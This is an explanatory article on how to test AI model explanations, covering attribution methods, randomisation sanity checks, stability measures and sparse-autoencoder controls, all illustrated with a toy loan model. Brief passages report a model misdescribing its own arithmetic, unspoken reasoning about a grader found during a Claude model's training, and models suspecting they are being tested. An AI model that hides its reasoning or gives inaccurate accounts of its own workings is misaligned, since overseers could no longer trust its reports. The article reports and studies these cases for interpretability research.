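# Testing explanations of AI models: stability, counterfactual tests and help in catching errors

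## What is an explanation of a model, and what can be tested about it?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, in the form of numbers, highlighted inputs or words. A doctor may want one to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, a rejected applicant to contest the decision, and a developer to find a bug. They cannot read the model's reasons directly, because a large neural network turns an input into an output through billions of arithmetic steps, none of which is labeled. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for producing explanations, but an explanation can sound plausible and have little to do with the model. Testing an explanation means looking for evidence that it fits the model and, separately, that it helps anyone.

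### The loan model

As an example, a small invented model scores the risk of lending to an applicant from three facts, each recorded as 0 or 1: a missed payment (M), a notice from a collections agency (C) and high debt (D).

risk = 0.1 + 0.5 × max(M, C) + 0.3 × D

The model denies the loan if the score is 0.5 or more. The term max(M, C) equals 1 if the applicant has a missed payment, a collections notice, or both. An applicant with all three marks against them scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the model denies the loan.

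Anyone can compute this model's output for all eight possible applicants, whereas almost no model in real use can be checked on every possible input. Even so, the reason for the denial is not obvious, because either the missed payment or the collections notice would have been enough on its own.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a box on a form) a number for its share in the output. One of the simplest methods uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", and computed how fast it would change as each pixel changed. A saliency map shows the sizes of these derivatives as a picture. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. The map relies on a straight-line approximation of the model around one image, so it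 holds only close to that image.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a prediction without access to the model's internal workings. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting random words or greying out random patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. For a prediction of flu, sneezing and headache might have positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even for inputs close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

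SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and note how much each addition moves the output. Then average over every possible order. For feature i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

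where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its starting value. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that work by adding up one number per feature, only this one combines that property with two others: absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

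Everything then depends on what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee used the model's average output given the features that are present. A simpler choice is to put a fixed reference value in place of each absent feature. With a reference of all zeros, the loan model starts from 0.1, and the six possible orders give:

| Order of adding | M adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, C, D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
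| M, D, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D, M, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, M, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C, D, M | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D, C, M | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.30** |

The three values sum to 0.80, the distance from 0.1 to 0.9. High debt gets the largest value, although an applicant with high debt alone would score 0.4 and get the loan. The values are correct, but they divide up the score, and the applicant cares about the decision. The values also depend on the reference. If the reference is someone with high debt alone, M and C keep their 0.25 each, but D drops to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveyed the whole family of methods and concluded that none is free of such assumptions.

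A rationale picks out a set of input features as the reason for a prediction, without assigning them numbers. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, required a rationale to be short and to be enough, by itself, to produce nearly the same prediction. They trained two networks together, one to select words from a text and one to predict from only those words, with a penalty for selecting many words or scattered ones. In a beer review that gave five stars for looks, the rationale was the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". An advantage of this method is that the predicting network can only have used the selected words, but the rationale doesn't show why the selecting network chose them. In the loan case, the missed payment is a sufficient rationale because it alone brings the score to 0.6, and the collections notice is also a sufficient rationale.

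A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it answered as it did. Many readers treat chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, as a self-explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the model's computation. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons for doubt, including that asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations from every model in its experiments helped other models predict what the explained model would do. Both papers can be right, because a text may contain information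 about a model's behaviour without describing how the model computed its answer.

Finally, interpretability tools read or change a model's internal activity to explain it. Some produce labels. A person or a second model looks at the inputs that most strongly activate one internal component and names what they have in common. Others produce whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to do this. One describes in words the numbers that make up the target model's internal state at a given word. The other rebuilds the numbers from the description alone, and the training rewards accurate rebuilding. That goal doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, and some descriptions contain plain errors, such as naming a particular king when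 the text only refers to his dynasty. Auditors still use the tool. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) mention its use during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, where it pointed to apparent reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the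 worst case. Usefulness is a third quality, which is whether people do some task better with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can have any one of these without the others. Barez and colleagues describe one that was only plausible. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying. This explanation is convincing but omits the lookup, so it would lead an engineer to look for the cause of arithmetic errors in the wrong place.

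Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heat map over the words of a text to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the odd-looking maps and so make better decisions, even though every map is false about what drove the output. This works only because the maps look plausible when the model is right. Faithfulness alone is easier to achieve. A printout of all the weights in a network represents it perfectly but would not persuade or help any reader.

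An explanation's usefulness also depends on who is using it. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list on which every item would change the outcome, with a scientist studying proteins, who can discard false leads and would rather have too many leads than miss a real one. They also warn that terminology is inconsistent, so the same property may be called "robustness" in one paper, "stability" in another and "fidelity" in a third.

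### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

At the most demanding level, people use the explanation while doing their real job. For the loan model, loan officers would go through actual files, and the researchers would count how many wrong denials they overturned. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to compare the model's explanations with ones written by humans. These studies give the most direct evidence of usefulness, but they are the slowest and most expensive to run.

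The middle level still tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or name a change to the input that would change the output.

At the cheapest level, a program scores explanations without human participants, using a stand-in for quality such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. They left open which stand-ins suit which real tasks.

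These levels do not correspond exactly to the three qualities. A choice between two explanations measures plausibility, and so does agreement with human answers. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people about three men whose joint payout depended on the best score any of them got. The men scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned $5, and the participants divided the credit among them. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives $3, $2 and nothing, than with the rival methods. The participants understood the payout rule completely, so they had a basis for judging. The result shows that SHAP matches people's sense of fair credit, but not that it reveals how an opaque model works. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. A model's rationale may match the human one even though the model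 never relied on it.

### Why the tests are indirect

For nearly every model of interest, nobody knows the model's true reasons, so we cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot solve this problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

Testers therefore work out a consequence that a faithful explanation should have, and check for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their tool could detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. They had no record of the model's beliefs, so they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic and checked whether the tool described such suspicion less often, which it did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an internal state that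 only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would have produced the same result. The objection is fair, and some version of it applies to most tests in this field, because the consequence can hold for reasons other than the explanation being faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use depend on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so models with identical outputs should get identical explanations. The second is that a model that gives similar outputs on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the important parts should change the output.

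All three assumptions can fail. The loan model's term max(M, C) could be rewritten as M + C − M × C, a different calculation with the same result for every applicant. The missed payment and collections notice do not contribute independently to the model's result. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, note that an explanation may change sharply between similar inputs because the model's behavior does, in which case the change is faithful. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, the first assumption is hard to apply to language models because they can answer the same question differently on two runs.

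A failed test is a reason to suspect an explanation, but passing a test supports it less than it may seem to. A single counterexample can show that a method is not always faithful, while proving that it always is might require checking every possible input. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

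The evidence is better when the tester controls the cause. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted a California feature, the model answered Sacramento. Bazzani and Mossing used a similar idea to build a task with a known answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, then removed the mark to see whether the model's answer changed.

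The main tests, in order, are these:

1. Change the model, for instance by scrambling its learned weights, and see whether the explanation changes with it.
2. Change the input slightly and measure the explanation's stability, meaning how little it changes.
3. Delete or replace the features that the explanation names and measure the change in the model's output (a removal test).
4. Show a reader the explanation and measure how well they predict the model's output on a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original (simulatability).
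5. Plant something in a prompt that moves a language model's answer, and check whether the self-explanation mentions it.
6. Count the share of the model's wrong outputs that users reject (the error-catching rate), with an explanation and without one.
7. Give users different kinds of explanation and compare how easily they catch errors.
8. Give developers or auditors a model with a known fault and see whether explanations lead them to it.
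9. Compare the scores from different tests with one another, and with the help that users actually get.

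## Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

An explanation of a model's output should change if someone replaces the model with a different one. Suppose we replace the weights 0.5 and 0.3 in the loan model with random numbers, so the score becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × max(M, C) + 0.1 × D. For the applicant with all three marks, the SHAP values change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. A method that gives a 1 to every mark on the applicant's file returns 1, 1 and 1 for both models. That output looks reasonable because the marks are real, but it contains no information about either model.

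### The two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the model randomisation test, they computed a saliency map for an image on a trained network, replaced trained weights with random numbers, computed the map again and measured how similar the two maps were. They randomised the layers in a cascade, starting with the one nearest the output and continuing until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers on their own.

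The label randomisation test changes what the network learns. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a fresh network on the result. Because this network could only memorise the labels, it did no better than guessing on new images, despite reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

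Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test only on the smaller networks. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. One kept the plus or minus sign of each pixel's number and the other ignored it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the edges in them.

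The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activity of the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its maps are sharper and more attractive than plain gradients, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

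Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images, gave a mixed result. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost at once when they were kept. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst judging by eye could mistake the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

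### Why an untrained network can give a good-looking map

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. Viewers expect the evidence for the label "bird" to lie on the bird, so an outline of the bird looks like an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues worked out how outlines can arise in a very simple network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter of random weights w over the image, takes a weighted sum of nine pixels at each position, sets negative sums to zero and adds up the rest to give the output f. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

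∂f/∂x(i, j) = Σ over k, m of a(i + k, j + m) × w(k, m)

where k and m each run over −1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 at positions where the weighted sum is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are switched on. Across a clear sky they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of a wing some are on and others off, and the value changes. The outline appears whatever random numbers the filter contains. The researchers suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

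Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also reproduce the picture through the multiplication itself. The black background pixels in an MNIST image have a value of zero, and zero times any gradient is zero, so only the digit can show up in the map.

### The choice of task and network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network that preserves the shape of its input may also produce a map of the digit, in which case the two maps match even though the method is sound. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

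In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld proposed comparing maps over a range of tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ over t of [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given that image. The original test covers only ordinary tasks such as naming the digit.

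They then designed tasks that a network can solve only by using part of the picture. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On whole digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images. The maps highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits and the added shape for a network trained to name shapes. In a third, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on the espresso alone. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

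So guided backpropagation can reveal something about what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example maps, and it does not help a user with an ordinary photograph of one object, because the maps of trained and untrained networks still look alike in that case. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should debug a model with a method whose explanations don't depend on the model. They objected that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the redesigned test, which leaves no reason to prefer one over the other.

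The result also varies with the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three systems that locate objects in photographs and scored by eye how much the maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The scores differ partly because guided backpropagation discards negative values at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method works much like the plain gradient on that network.

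### Randomising from the top down

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two flaws in the cascade. One is that noise scores well. SSIM multiplies two factors, and one of them is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, which makes this factor very small when c is small. A method that printed fresh random dots for every model would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may be part of why the plain gradient does so well.

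The other flaw is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on the grass, and a faithful map must leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the classifier VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed faint. In ResNet-34, connections that bypass each block of layers carry much of the signal. After the researchers randomised one layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, so the model had not changed much and its explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

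These flaws help to explain a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation does worse than integrated gradients under randomisation, but it did better when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) also found that guided backpropagation did better on VGG16 when they replaced the top-ranked 20% of pixels. It scored 2.30, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 1.59 for a random map, where higher is better. They had used separate images to select the layer for guided backpropagation but did no such tuning for integrated gradients, so the gap may be somewhat too large.

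The objection about lower layers is much weaker at the end of the cascade, where every layer is random and the guided backpropagation maps in the original experiments had still not changed. A faithful method must still give different maps for two models that respond to different parts of an image. Failing the test counts against a method only if the tester has reason to think that the models differ in this way. Passing it is not enough to show that a method is faithful, as the random dots demonstrate.

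A higher score does not mean a better explanation either. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomised ten layers in each of several image classifiers and scored the change in each explanation map as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new versions. For integrated gradients, the score was 0.71 on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.99 on one pretrained on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM, the scores were 0.59 and 0.90. But pretraining did not consistently improve how well the maps matched the regions that human annotators had marked.

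### The choice of similarity measure

Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small classifier for medical images that produces its own map, with one value for each of 196 patches. In an audit, Angelakis randomised all the weights and compared the maps from before and after on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. The audit also covered five other methods. Attention rollout traces how information flows between patches through the layers of a transformer, and a variant adds gradients. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

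| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Cosine similarity treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures whether the two lists point in the same direction. The built-in map barely changed by that measure, which would be a clear failure. But the rank correlation shows that the patches did not keep their order, and the overlap between the two sets of highest-ranked patches was 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected from two unrelated rankings, so the map passes on both of these measures.

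The cosine is misleading because every value in these maps is positive and most are close to the average, so any two maps point in roughly the same direction. The loan model is a smaller example. Its SHAP values before and after randomisation have a cosine similarity of 0.89, even though high debt went from the largest value to the smallest and the rank correlation is −1.

Angelakis concluded that integrated gradients depended most clearly on the weights under all the measures. The table doesn't support this for the overlap, where integrated gradients has the second-highest figure of the six. With only 28 images, small differences between methods mean little, but the disagreement between measures is large. SSIM can also be misleading. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that random weights in Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, which raised the similarity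 score even though the pattern had shifted.

### Random networks as a control for interpretability tools

The same control applies to tools that label a network's internal parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer of a larger network. It has very many units but can use only a few at a time, and researchers hope each unit will match one recognisable concept. A language model then labels each unit from the passages that activate it. To score a label, a language model receives the label and passages with certain words marked, and judges whether those words activated the unit.

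In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score shows that the tool has found something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the input, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so no word had a consistent representation.

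In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. Earlier researchers had found that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, so a test that works on a small network may not work on a large one.

The labels for a random network can be correct. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity, so a unit might respond only to "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" would predict its activity perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't show that the unit reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be describing a random network faithfully, and they recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*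 (2026) also examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

The problem may be worse for language than for other data. Earlier work on chess found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because most words are rare and already carry a meaning, so text gives the autoencoder sparse, meaningful patterns even when the network is untrained. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare.

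One measure that Heap and colleagues calculated, how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not grow with depth, and many units responded to only one word or a few.

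## Does the explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

If two inputs are almost identical and a model gives both the same answer, most people would expect the same explanation for both. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons to want this. An explanation that is valid around an input should also hold for its close neighbours, and anyone who uses the explanation as a simplified version of the model near that input needs it to stay roughly constant there.

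### Same prediction, different explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagined a doctor who uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. It would be alarming if the map highlighted a different region for a scan that looked identical. To test how easily this could happen, they took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They explained each prediction with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. Then they altered the photographs, limiting how much any pixel could change and keeping the predicted label the same.

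As a baseline, the researchers randomly raised or lowered the value of every pixel. When each pixel changed by 8 units, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The researchers also searched for the most damaging changes by taking 300 small steps, each in the direction that most altered the map. One version moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and another increased the importance assigned to a chosen region. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck while the network still classified the picture as "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

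The 30% figure overstates the harm from random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so the doctor might well have picked the same region. The targeted changes, however, did move the highlighted region.

The cause is the model's curvature, which is how fast its gradient changes as the input changes. If H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by roughly Hδ. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a curved model with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their finding that the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack.

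### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the explanation of input x as a list of numbers, x′ runs over all inputs within a small distance ε of x, and the double bars stand for length. No value of L is correct in general, so they used L only to compare methods. On MNIST digits, small changes to the input significantly changed the explanations from every method they tried, and LIME's most of all. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the worst change they found moved the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map. Some data, such as criminal records sorted into categories, does not allow tiny changes, so they compared each case with its nearest real neighbours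 instead.

The ratio can grow without limit for gradients in ReLU networks. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore dropped the division and measured maximum sensitivity:

S(x) = max over x′ within distance r of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

This stays finite as long as the explanation's numbers do, and a tester can estimate it by sampling random neighbours.

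Neither formula takes account of what happens inside the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argued that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the two inputs are close and receive the same label. Their relative stability is

R(x) = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(d(x, x′), c)

Dividing the change by E(x), feature by feature, turns it into a percentage, so methods with very different scales can be compared. The constant c prevents division by zero. The distance d can be the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal representation, or the change in its output scores. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

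Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a random control on three datasets about credit, bail and income, using 100 test cases and 50 slightly altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable when they measured the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's representation or output.

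### Why a correct explanation can be unstable

The model f = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), because a small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount and a small change in x₂ has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1), although the output is still 1.00. The table compares four explanations of this model at the two points. Its last two columns give the quantities that the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity use, calculated for this one pair.

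| Explanation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Change per unit of input | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 1.41 |
| Gradient averaged over noise (σ = 0.1) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 | 0.08 |
| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 0.014 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

If the two points move ten times closer together, to (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000), the gradient still changes by 1.41, but its ratio rises to 1,000. Both gradients are still exactly right about the effect of a tiny change in the input. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly said of their own attacks that the saliency map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the fragility is in the network itself.

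SHAP is stable here because, unlike the gradient, it divides the output between the two inputs, starting from a baseline of zero. The inputs are nearly equal, so their shares are too. The stability scores can't show whether the gradient or SHAP is the better explanation, because that depends on what the user wants to know.

A constant explanation is perfectly stable, but it would be the same for any model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledged that this "vacuous constant explanation" gets the best possible score on their measure. Stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It helps to add the randomisation test from the previous section, because constant explanations fail it, while random dots fail the stability test. But a method that printed one fixed pattern for each model, computed from the model's weights, would pass both tests.

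A common remedy for instability is to average explanations over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this averaging limits the Lipschitz ratio. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, the spread of the noise, and does not depend on the number of input features. More noise therefore gives more stability, but it also blurs real differences. With σ = 10 in the example above, the averaged gradient at (2, 0) is about (0.56, 0.44), although x₂ could rise by almost 2 without any effect.

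Subhash and colleagues warn that smoothing an explanation by averaging can drastically reduce its faithfulness, but Yeh and colleagues found that a modest amount can improve it. They measured infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the actual change when the input changes substantially. On MNIST, smoothing the plain gradient cut its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They proved that such a gain is possible when the explanation is much more sensitive than the model. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and on CIFAR-10 smoothing left the gradient's sensitivity at 1.15.

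In the same experiments, the explanation with by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, also had the highest sensitivity, 1.33. Its low infidelity was expected, because Yeh and colleagues had designed it to minimise that measure. An explanation can therefore fit a model well, as measured by infidelity, and still be less stable than others.

### Changes in the input, the method or the model

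An explanation can also change when the input does not. Because LIME's altered copies are random, two runs on the same image can give different coefficients. The Lipschitz estimate does not separate this noise from a response to the input, and it can exaggerate the noise. If two runs differ by 0.01 through sampling alone and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 10. A tester can check for this noise by running LIME several times on an unchanged input. Drawing more samples reduces the noise but does not affect the gradient of max(x₁, x₂), which involves no sampling.

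Retraining is a third source. Suppose that in a lender's records every applicant with a missed payment also has a collections notice. One training run might produce a model that gives 0.5 to the missed payment and ignores the notice, and another might do the reverse. The two models agree on every applicant in the records, but for the applicant with all three marks, one model's SHAP values are 0.5, 0 and 0.3 and the other's are 0, 0.5 and 0.3. Both explanations are faithful, and the difference matters to the lender because it shows that the data did not determine which model the training would find. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets separate requirements for small input changes, redundant features, shifts in the data, and gradual change, including model updates.

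Finally, someone may change the explanation on purpose. Sarpong and Commey note that such manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the model's predictions.

### Which inputs count as similar?

All these measures need a rule for which inputs should share an explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes two definitions of stability from earlier work. Under the first, similar instances should have similar explanations. Under the second, an explanation should change little when "unimportant features" vary slightly. The second is closer to what a user wants, but the tester must already know which features are unimportant.

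Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argued that the model should help decide. Two images may look alike to a person and be very different to the network. When they added noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half the copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. They therefore count x′ as similar to x only if it is close to x and

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ

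where F is the model's raw score for the predicted class. To find such images, they trained a separate image generator for each original, and then averaged the distance between the explanations.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of networks, one trained properly and one stopped early. For CIFAR-10, the two were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the properly trained network and fourth on the one stopped early. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, for all three datasets. They took this as evidence that the new measure assesses the explanation method and not the quality of the network.

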